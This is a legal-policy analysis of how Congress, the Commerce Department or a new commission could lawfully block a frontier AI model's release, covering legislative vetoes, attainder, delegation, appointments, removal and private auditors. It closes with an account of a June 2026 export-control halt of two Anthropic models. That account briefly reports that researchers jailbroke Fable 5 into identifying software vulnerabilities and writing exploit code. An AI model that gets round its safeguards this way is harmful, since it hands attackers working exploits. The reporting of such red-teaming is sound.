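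Under the original text, the Commerce Department would have to send each licence application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the buyer had not supported and would not support the Chinese military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips. Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution against it during the 30 days. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the government produced a national security strategy.

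The bill copied the arms law's House procedure too, so the committee could prevent a vote by not reporting a resolution. Congress would have to enact the resolution within 30 days, and Trump could take up to a third of that time to decide whether to sign it. Congress could pass another law later if the goods had not yet shipped.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. Khawam explains that under this version Congress would review proposed sales of less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and would have 60 days to do so during the summer recess. The Commerce Department would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's best Blackwell models, with no vote in Congress and no emergency exception for the President.

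Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren backed a companion bill, which AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists as introduced on 30 April. In July, Banks got the measure into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The White House contributed provisions on Chinese access to American chips through data centres in other countries, but it had not endorsed the bill by 11 November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

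Lawmakers circulated another revision in November. Lau and colleagues report that, under this version, China could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the ban would last at least 18 months. Both accounts could be right if the ban had no end date but the Commerce Department could change the definition of an advanced chip after 18 months. The original bill gave the department a similar power over the bill's technical thresholds.

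Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose agreement the sponsors needed approved adding the measure to the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Attaching a measure to such a bill can avoid the need for a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, because a President who wants the rest of the bill may sign a provision he dislikes. Congress could attach a ban on Model M in the same way, though the defence bill's timetable is unlikely to fit a 45-day notice period.

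David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, agreed with a social media post that called the chip bill an attack on the President's authority. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and that Presidents control exports largely because Congress lets them. The case for congressional control over model releases would rest mainly on Congress's power over interstate commerce. Under either power, the joint resolution goes to the President, so it satisfies the lawmaking procedure that the House ignored in *INS v. Chadha*.

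Opponents still call the chip bill a veto. In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Mario Ottero of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argues that a "congressional veto" would make American suppliers look unreliable, and that foreign customers worried about losing access after an unpredictable vote might buy elsewhere. The worry is reasonable for model releases too, since a hospital may not want to build its systems around a model that Congress could ban next month. The arms record suggests that Congress would rarely succeed in blocking a release, but a developer would still have to plan for the possibility.

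Khawam prefers congressional review to a permanent ban, even for the best chips, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. Congress would have to pass another law to remove it, and might never do so. Similarly, if Congress banned Model M because the model could find weaknesses in software, the ban might remain after defenders had fixed those weaknesses and foreign developers had released equally capable models. If Congress instead passed a resolution that expired after six months, supporters would have to make the case again.

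### Making every release depend on a new law

Congress could reverse the default and prohibit every frontier release until it passed a law allowing it. A statute might say:

> No developer may release a covered model unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving the release.

Either chamber could then keep Model M off the market by doing nothing. This would differ legally from *INS v. Chadha*, because the original statute would already have prohibited the release, and a chamber that declined to act would leave the law unchanged.

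Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, proposed in his 1984 lecture *The Legislative Veto After Chadha* that Congress could provide that an agency's decision would take effect only if Congress confirmed it by law. With a guaranteed vote in each chamber, this would recreate much of the old legislative veto. The important difference is that the President could also reject the decision. Courts would have no reason to strike down a measure that both chambers had passed and the President had signed.

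The REINS Act, a Republican proposal, would use the same approach for major regulations, generally those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. A major regulation would not take effect unless Congress approved it by joint resolution within 70 working days, although the President could put one into effect temporarily in an emergency. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them. Critics object that a single chamber could defeat a regulation by inaction, while supporters reply that a single chamber can already defeat any bill that way.

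The REINS Act uses the same procedure, but it would usually help AI developers. If Congress failed to approve a costly regulation requiring safety tests, developers could still release models without them. Under the drafted clause, congressional inaction would prevent developers from releasing any models. Inaction therefore protects either developers or the public, depending on what the law already allows before the vote.

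Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's chip bill, H.R. 5022, would put the burden on companies. According to congress.wiki, each shipment of advanced AI chips to China would require a Commerce Department security review and then a joint resolution allowing that specific shipment, with narrow exceptions, including for humanitarian uses. This system would be difficult to apply to AI models because developers change them so often. If five companies each planned four releases a year, Congress would need to pass 20 laws a year to allow them all, and more if major updates counted as new releases.

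Congress would find AI approvals even harder to handle one by one than the immigrants' hardship bills it gave up on, because members would need to understand technical tests that they might not be able to discuss in public. They could pass a single resolution covering several models, but then one disputed model could delay the others. A fast track would have to guarantee a vote in both chambers, or the approval of a safe model could fail because leaders had scheduled something else.

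### Charters from Congress

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would reduce the number of votes by having Congress approve companies instead of releases. She published it on 1 October 2026 as a policy framework, not a bill. Under the framework, every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026).

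Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposed framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. A new agency, the National AI Charter Authority, would decide for smaller companies. Every charter would need renewed approval after ten years. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a large bank that built its own model would have to apply.

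If the developer of Model M already had a charter, Congress would not have to vote on the release. The framework would send high-risk systems to isolated government testing facilities and require federal approval before release, a requirement that would work as an agency veto. Congress would consider the developer's initial charter application and any request for renewal.

The renewal vote would give each chamber enormous power. If the developer's charter expired in June 2037 and either the House or the Senate refused to vote on renewal, the company might have to stop operating, even if its models had passed every test. A President could also veto the renewal. Members could demand changes that had little to do with safety, such as a new data centre in their state. A bill could reduce this risk by extending the old charter until Congress decided, but then a chamber could no longer close the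 company by refusing to vote.

The framework takes national banks as one of its models. An agency now charters those banks, but Congress once chartered a national bank itself. In 1832 it passed a bill renewing the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, but Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the Bank lost its federal charter in 1836. An AI charter would also need the President's agreement. If Jayapal's eventual bill let Congress approve a company by a resolution that did not go to the President, the approval would fail under *INS v. Chadha* because it would lift a legal restriction.

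### When a law names one company

A joint resolution blocking Model M's release would satisfy bicameralism and presentment, but the model's developer could still challenge it under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Several courts have applied this protection to companies or assumed that it covers them. The resolution would single out one developer's product without a trial, so the main question would probably be whether blocking the release was a punishment.

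The leading case is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law ordering a federal agency to take control of his presidential papers and tapes. The law named him and applied to no other President. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Nixon was "a legitimate class of one". His agreement with the agency would have allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually, while other recent Presidents had already placed their papers in libraries.

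The Court asked whether the law resembled a traditional punishment, such as imprisonment, confiscation or a ban on practising a profession. It also asked whether the burden on Nixon reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record showed that Congress meant to punish him. The Court found that preserving evidence and historical records was a sufficient purpose. A law can therefore seriously harm one person without being a bill of attainder.

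The federal appeals court in Washington applied the same approach to a company in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Congress had banned federal agencies from using the Russian company's security software because it feared Russia could exploit the software. The court found that the ban protected government computers and was not a punishment for the company's conduct. Kaspersky could still sell its software to other customers. A ban on releasing Model M would be harsher, because the developer could not sell it to anyone.

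The same court considered a more severe restriction in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024). A federal law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose the services the app needed to operate in the United States. The law named both companies but let the President designate other apps through a separate process. The court held that the law was not a bill of attainder because it served national security and allowed TikTok to continue under a new owner. The Supreme Court later upheld the law against a free-speech challenge without ruling on attainder.

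The ruling would help Congress defend a resolution against Model M, especially if the developer could end the ban by fixing a specific problem. For example, the resolution could allow the release once independent testers found that the model no longer gave useful help with biological weapons. An unconditional ban with no end date would be easier to challenge, because the developer could do nothing to end it.

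Congress can lose these cases if it appears to be punishing a company for past behaviour. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York struck down a state law that stopped an electricity company from charging customers for the costs of a nuclear plant's shutdown. The legislature had blamed the company for failing to take reasonable care, and the court concluded that the state was punishing it for its past conduct, not just setting prices.

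A resolution that called the developer of Model M reckless because of an earlier security breach would invite the same objection. So would speeches by members who said they wanted to make an example of its chief executive. A safer resolution would describe what Model M can do, explain why releasing it would be dangerous, and leave the developer free to sell its other products.

The developer would also look for comparable models that Congress had left alone. If a competitor had released a model in February with the same test results, a ban on Model M in March would look less like a safety measure. Congress could avoid this problem by banning every model that reached a stated level of danger in a stated test. But someone would have to run the test and decide which models had reached that level, so Congress would probably have to give the decision to an agency.

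## Giving the veto to an agency

*INS v. Chadha* allows Congress to give the veto to an agency, because an official who applies a statute is carrying out a decision Congress already made through the full lawmaking procedure. Chief Justice Burger wrote in a footnote that the only remaining question is whether Congress delegated too much power.

His explanation works only if the statute gives the official something to apply. Suppose Congress enacted this:

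> The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit the release of any AI model.

Congress would have decided nothing about which models are too dangerous. The Secretary could block Model M and allow an identical model from a rival, and a judge would have no statutory standard for reviewing either decision.

### How much guidance Congress must give

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which cannot delegate it. Congress can still leave an agency some discretion if the statute contains an intelligible principle to guide the agency. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a charge on phone companies.

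The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay for subsidies to rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter it sets the share of revenue they owe, which was 25.2 per cent at the start of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that Congress had unlawfully handed over its power to tax, because the statute set no maximum.

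Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the policy an agency should pursue and the limits of its power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. The statute told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which Kagan read to mean no less than the program needed and no more. The statute also let the FCC subsidise only services that were essential, affordable and already common in American homes.

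Congress must give an agency more guidance when it gives the agency more power. It can say very little when it lets an agency define a "country elevator" for storing grain, but it must say more about decisions that affect the whole economy. Even so, the Court has found the guidance inadequate in only two cases, both in 1935. One statute let the President ban shipments of petroleum products without specifying when or why he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for entire industries. The Court has upheld instructions to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" and to set "just and reasonable" rates.

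Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. They thought a statute that raises money needs a tax rate or at least a cap. Kagan replied that a cap can be meaningless. Under the dissenters' rule, she said, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion for any purpose, but could not let it collect only what a carefully defined programme cost.

An order against Model M would not raise money, so the argument about caps would not apply to it, but Gorsuch's broader view of delegation might. In a 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Thomas, he argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself but may let officials fill in details or find the facts that bring a rule into effect. A law banning every model that reached a stated level of danger could satisfy even this stricter test, because the Secretary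 would mainly be finding facts about Model M. The law would probably fail the test if it let the Secretary choose the level of danger.

Historical practice gives some support to broader delegations. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with Kagan, listed several from the 1790s. Congress let the President impose a trade embargo whenever he thought public safety required it, and let three officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important". These are imperfect precedents for an AI veto. An inventor denied a patent could still sell the invention, but a developer denied permission for Model M could not release it.

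### When an agency needs clear authority

The intelligible principle test may have survived because the Court found other ways to limit agencies. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, points to two: judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, and the major questions doctrine makes them sceptical when an agency claims a very large power based on vague wording.

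The Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency had read this as allowing it to shift the country's electricity production from coal towards cleaner sources. Six justices rejected that reading because Congress had not clearly authorised such a large change. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress uses broad language because it cannot foresee every problem an agency will face.

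Her objection is clearly strong in the case of AI, since no legislator writing a safety law in 1970 could have mentioned frontier models. But the Court had applied the same reasoning to a safety law earlier in 2022. It held that the workplace safety agency's duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not give the agency the power to impose a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

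In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize tariffs Trump had imposed under it. The 1977 statute lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. Trump had argued that this included the power to tax imports from any country at any rate.

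Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps, in which only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The Act lists nine things the President may do, including "prohibit" and "nullify", but does not mention tariffs or duties. All six agreed that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax.

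More justices could apply the doctrine in a case about Model M than did in the tariff case. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito voted to uphold the tariffs, but all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*. According to CBS News, Kavanaugh argued that Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs and that the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. An order stopping an American company from selling a model to American customers would be much harder to describe as foreign affairs, so as many as six justices might require clear congressional authority for it.

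The government would have a strong incentive to present the order as a response to a foreign threat. Roberts rejected a general exception for emergency statutes, warning that emergencies can become a pretext for taking power from Congress. He also rejected the argument that tariffs should be exempt because they affect foreign relations, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers with foreign effects. Only two justices joined this part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts as a majority ruling would.

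### Three standards for blocking Model M

Suppose tests suggest that an AI model could help a user make a biological weapon, and the Commerce Secretary orders the developer not to release it. The developer argues that Congress delegated too much power and that the statute does not clearly authorise the order. The outcome would depend on the statute's wording.

| Standard in the statute | Enough guidance? | Clear authority? | Likely result |
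|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe", with no definition | Probably, if a court reads it narrowly | Yes for weapons, doubtful for remote social harms | Order probably stands |
| "Imminent catastrophic risk", defined by the kind and scale of harm | Yes | Yes | Order stands |
| A general power in an older statute | Usually | Probably not | Order probably falls |

#### "Unsafe"

A statute could let the Secretary block any model that is "unsafe". The word is no vaguer than "public interest", which the Court has accepted in other laws after reading the rest of each statute to find out what Congress wanted the agency to protect. If an AI statute contained no further guidance, judges would have little basis for deciding whether "unsafe" refers to biological weapons, bad medical advice, job losses or political bias.

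Drug regulation shows how much the surrounding provisions can help. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and federal law also requires officials to judge the drug under the conditions of use on its label. Frontier models have no comparable label. The same model might write software and answer chemistry questions, so Congress would need to specify which uses the Secretary should consider.

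A court would probably interpret "unsafe" narrowly before it would strike down the statute. In 1980, four justices reviewing the Labor Department's restriction on benzene, an industrial chemical, read the workplace safety law as allowing the restriction only if the department first found a significant risk. They did so partly to avoid a delegation that might be unconstitutional. A judge could similarly read "unsafe" as requiring a significant risk of serious physical harm. Strong evidence about biological weapons would then support the order against Model M. But if the Secretary had blocked the model because it might put accountants out of work, the developer could argue that Congress had never clearly given the department control over the labour market.

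#### "Imminent catastrophic risk"

The FRONTIER Act's standard is much safer legally. The bill sets numerical thresholds for casualties and damage, lists the ways a model must contribute to them, and expressly allows the Secretary to suspend a model. A developer could hardly argue that Congress had used vague language to hide the power to stop a release.

The numerical thresholds help, but they would not be enough by themselves to make the statute constitutional. A law that let the Secretary block any model "capable of causing more than 50 deaths" would be far too broad, because almost any general-purpose technology can be misused. The FRONTIER definition is narrower because it combines a harm threshold with specific dangers, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control.

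The bill still leaves the Secretary to decide how likely the disaster must be before the risk counts as "foreseeable and material". If evaluators thought there was a 1 per cent chance that Model M would contribute to a deadly attack in its first year, one Secretary might consider the risk material while another might not. The Court allows officials this kind of judgment, but Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the Secretary to estimate the probability and explain why it was too high.

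The bill's time limits would also help it under the major questions doctrine. Roberts contrasted Trump's unlimited tariffs with powers that Congress had granted explicitly and with limits, such as one allowing temporary import duties of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. A provisional order that expires after 45 days looks more like those limited powers. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date, but it does at least expressly grant the power to order a shutdown.

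Homeland Security's annual power to change that bill's definitions would be easier to challenge. The FCC statute also let the agency update its programme, because Congress expected phone technology to change. Kagan accepted this "evolving level" of service because the criteria for subsidies stayed the same. Congress could likewise state the dangers and criteria in the statute and let Homeland Security update only the technical thresholds.

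#### A power inferred from an older law

If Congress passed none of these bills, officials might look for authority in a statute with no provisions on AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair" business practices. The statute defines these as practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, when consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and no benefit outweighs it. The commission might argue that releasing Model M meets that definition.

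The commission would probably win on delegation, because the definition provides a real standard, but lose on authority. People killed in a biological attack might never have bought anything from the developer, so a court would first have to decide whether they were the "consumers" Congress had in mind. The court would also ask why Congress would have created a licensing system for the AI industry without saying so. The commission could reply that it was stopping only one product, but the same interpretation would let it stop any frontier model, and courts consider the full extent of the power an agency claims.

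The FTC could more plausibly issue a narrower order that barred the developer from selling access to Model M until it fixed a flaw that exposed customers' files, because the agency has used its power over unfair practices against companies with poor data security.

The emergency statute from the tariff case expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President must also be responding to an emergency caused by a threat that comes largely from abroad. The President could therefore use the statute more easily to stop a sale to a foreign government than to keep Model M from customers in Ohio. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export-control powers instead.

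### Who may sign the order

The official who applies the standard must also be validly appointed. The Constitution divides officials with significant federal authority into two groups. The President must nominate principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers have supervisors below the President, and Congress can let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint them without a Senate vote. Ordinary employees do not need to be appointed in any of these ways.

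A cabinet secretary could therefore sign the order against Model M. If the Commerce Secretary delegated the job to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, the director would need a valid appointment as an officer, because anyone who can stop a company from selling its main product has significant authority. If a lower-ranking manager had hired the director as an ordinary employee, the developer could challenge the order even if all its findings were correct.

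The Supreme Court considered a similar mistake in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had chosen the judges who heard the agency's cases. The Court ruled that these judges were officers because they held continuing positions and had important powers over evidence and hearings. The commission itself should therefore have appointed them. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of the judges had found liable, won a new hearing before a different official.

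The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the officer who hears a developer's objections. The Secretary heads a department, so the appointment would be valid if that official is an inferior officer.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) also limits who can make final decisions within the executive branch. The Commerce Secretary had properly appointed the government's patent judges as inferior officers, but nobody else in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court held that only a principal officer could have that much unsupervised power, so it let the director of the Patent Office, whom the Senate confirms, review the judges' rulings.

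Suppose Congress wanted to keep politics out of AI releases and gave the final decision to three technical experts appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The developer of Model M could object that the experts were acting as principal officers without Senate confirmation. Congress could address this objection by having the President nominate the experts and the Senate confirm them, or by letting the Secretary reverse their decision. The second option would be simpler, but it would bring back the political control Congress wanted to avoid.

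### Whether an AI commission could be independent

Several politicians want a new body to regulate AI. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring. In a policy framework earlier in 2026, the White House opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, Zweifel-Keegan reported. If Congress created one anyway, it could place the body outside any existing department, but it probably could not stop the President from dismissing the body's leaders.

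For most of the last century, Congress could create commissions whose members served fixed terms and could be removed only for neglecting their duties or for misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but began to limit that precedent long before abandoning it. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), for example, the Court held that Congress could not give such protection from removal to the single director of a powerful financial regulator.

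In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued to get her job back. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who cannot be responsible for officials he has no power to remove. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which the majority considered executive work. Sotomayor wrote for the dissenters that the Constitution has no removal clause and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also warned that the decision would cause chaos because it left the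 status of many other officials unclear.

An AI commission with power to block releases would almost certainly fall under the new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An order forbidding the developer to release Model M would do that. The rule would still apply if the commission had five members, long terms or a technical mission.

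Supporters might compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, but AI regulation lacks the history behind the Fed's protection. The Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors by five votes to four on the same day it ruled against Slaughter. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) explains that Roberts relied on the founders' belief that monetary policy should be free from political interference. Jayapal's proposed charter authority would borrow ideas from bank regulation, but it would license companies rather than set interest rates.

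Congress might still be able to protect a technical official with less power from dismissal. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect inferior officers in this way, and it had earlier allowed protection for some with limited duties and no control over policy. If CAISI's director only tested Model M and reported the results, Congress would have a reasonable argument for protecting the director's job. The argument would be much weaker if the director could also sign the order blocking the release.

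The commission could survive if its members lost their protection from being fired. In *Seila Law*, the Court struck down only the restriction on firing the director and left the financial regulator in operation. Congress might therefore create an AI commission expecting it to be independent and end up with one that answered to the President. Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies so much power without that independence. Members of Congress who feel this way about AI could write the law so that the commission would lose its blocking power if a court struck down the commissioners' protection, as they could do with a legislative veto.

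### The risk of political favouritism

The danger of presidential control is that a president could use the veto to punish critics. Suppose the developer's chief executive criticises Trump in March 2027, and Trump tells the Commerce Secretary to block Model M. If the Secretary refuses, Trump can dismiss the Secretary and look for a more willing replacement. This is plausible, given that the ABA Journal described the firing of Slaughter and Bedoya as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

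Roberts, writing for the majority, worried instead that officials whom the President cannot control often become more obedient to Congress, not more neutral. NASA's dealings with the Appropriations Committees show that this can happen, although NASA was never an independent commission. His solution was political accountability, since voters would know that the President was responsible for an agency's decisions. That would do little to help a developer whose model became obsolete before the next election.

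The wording of the statute can provide more practical protection. If the statute only required a finding that Model M was "unsafe," a new Secretary could easily make that finding and conceal the real reason for the order. Inventing evidence that the model could help make a biological weapon would be harder, especially if the law required written findings and a court could examine them. Congress could also require the Secretary to explain why comparable models from other companies remained available.

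These requirements restrain a Secretary who wants to block a model, but they do little to stop one from protecting a friend's company by not acting. The FRONTIER Act says when the Secretary may suspend a model, but it does not require the Secretary to use this emergency power. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. His department might therefore use the power too little.

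Congress could require agreement between the parties without protecting commissioners from being fired. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still set voting rules and require a minimum number of members to be present. If a commission had three Republicans and two Democrats and needed four votes to act, the Republicans could not block Model M without persuading at least one Democrat.

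That protection could fail if the President fired both Democrats. The three remaining members could never reach four votes, so the commission would stop working until the Senate confirmed new members. If developers could release models unless the commission blocked them, every model would then go ahead, and a President who opposed AI regulation would gain by emptying the commission. If releases needed the commission's approval, none would go ahead, and a President who wanted to stop them could leave seats vacant.

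The Democratic Senate would have some influence over replacements because it could reject the President's nominees, but doing so would leave the commission without enough members to act. Congress could lower this risk by letting the Commerce Secretary make temporary decisions until it had enough, though a President who controlled the Secretary might then prefer to leave the seats empty.

### When an auditor's finding can stop a release

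An agency may not have enough experts to test every frontier model itself. The FRONTIER Act would therefore rely partly on independent verification organizations, the private auditors that large developers would have to hire. These auditors could find dangers the government had missed, but the Constitution limits what the auditors could do in response.

The leading case against giving regulatory power to private parties is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let some coal producers set wages and working hours for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court objected that this gave private parties power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. An AI law would invite the same objection if it let a board of leading developers decide whether a rival could release Model M. Board members could block the release to protect their own sales while claiming to protect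 the public.

Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers could propose prices but a federal agency set them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Private companies had an interest in the outcome under both laws, but the new one let the agency reject their proposals.

The FCC case confirmed that private parties can do much of an agency's work. A private company estimated the cost of the FCC's subsidy programmes, and the agency used those estimates to calculate what phone companies owed. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. Kagan replied that how often an agency rejects advice does not determine whether the arrangement is lawful. The figures took effect only if the FCC approved them, and the FCC also controlled the company's budget and wrote the rules the company followed.

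Under this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's referral process should be lawful. An auditor could report Model M to the Commerce Secretary, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The process would remain valid even if the Secretary agreed with the auditor every time, as long as the decision was really the Secretary's. However, the department would need evidence that met the bill's standard to defend the order in court, so it would be unwise to copy the auditor's conclusion without checking it.

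A sponsor who worried about delay might write a stronger rule:

> If an independent verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer may not release the model unless the Secretary overrules the finding.

Letting an auditor's finding block a release automatically would probably be unconstitutional, because the block would start before any official had considered the finding and would continue if the Secretary did nothing. The FCC's rules also seemed to approve the contribution rate automatically after 14 days, but by then the agency had already reviewed the figures and set the rate. Congress could let the government stop an AI release almost as quickly by having the auditor contact the Secretary at once and letting the Secretary sign a provisional order the same day.

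Litigation over horse racing shows how much the details of agency supervision matter. In 2020 Congress gave a private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national racing rules under the FTC's supervision. At first the FTC could reject a proposed rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute or earlier rules. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2022 that this gave the organisation too much control over policy. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules or write its own, and another appeals court upheld the revised law in 2023.

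Courts then disagreed about enforcement under the revised law. The racing authority could investigate and punish people, and the FTC usually reviewed its decisions only afterwards. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that this was unlawful, but two other appeals courts disagreed because the FTC could write rules giving itself more control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider in light of its ruling on the FCC.

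An AI auditor would be less vulnerable to constitutional challenge if it tested models and reported problems without imposing penalties or suspending releases, even for a week. The Commerce Department should also be able to change the tests and reject the auditor's findings. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the auditor, not the department, was deciding which models reached the market.

Bullock found a different weakness in the June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act. The draft let auditors assess a developer's safeguards but did not clearly state what would happen if they found them inadequate. He suggested that CAISI might try to fill the gap through rulemaking, but warned that courts have recently been sceptical of such broad readings of an agency's power. A rule requiring developers to obey every auditor's recommendation would face another problem, because neither Congress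 nor an agency can hand governmental power to private parties. CAISI would do better to review each recommendation and issue the binding order itself, if the statute clearly allowed it.

Private certification raises a related problem. Suppose Congress forbade the release of Model M until an approved private auditor certified it. Federal workplace rules already require recognised private laboratories to approve some equipment, so requiring a certificate is not unlawful just because a private body issues it. But those laboratories test products against published standards, and the government decides which laboratories to recognise. An AI auditor with no clear standard could withhold a certificate for almost any reason. The system would be much easier to defend if developers could appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

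An auditor could also be too lenient. In discussing a similar Illinois law, Bullock warned that companies might choose the auditors who caused them the least trouble. The June draft would have let CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest and withdraw an auditor's licence, but it would also have protected auditors from some lawsuits, according to Zweifel-Keegan. If a lenient auditor certified Model M and the certificate automatically allowed its release, the developer would have no reason to object to the auditor's private power, and others might find the certificate as hard to challenge in court as a mistaken clearance by the department.

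## The June 2026 export-control halt of two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department in effect took two frontier models off the market in June 2026, before Congress had passed any law on AI releases. It used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government restrict exports of civilian technology that foreign militaries could use. The halt lasted 18 days, and no court decided whether it was legal.

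### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners to use for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access to it, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

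The export regulations broadly define a foreign person as a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, an Indian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

The restriction allowed Americans to keep using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

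### What worried the government

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report before Lutnick sent the letter.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks said the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

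Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had examined the original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order from the same department.

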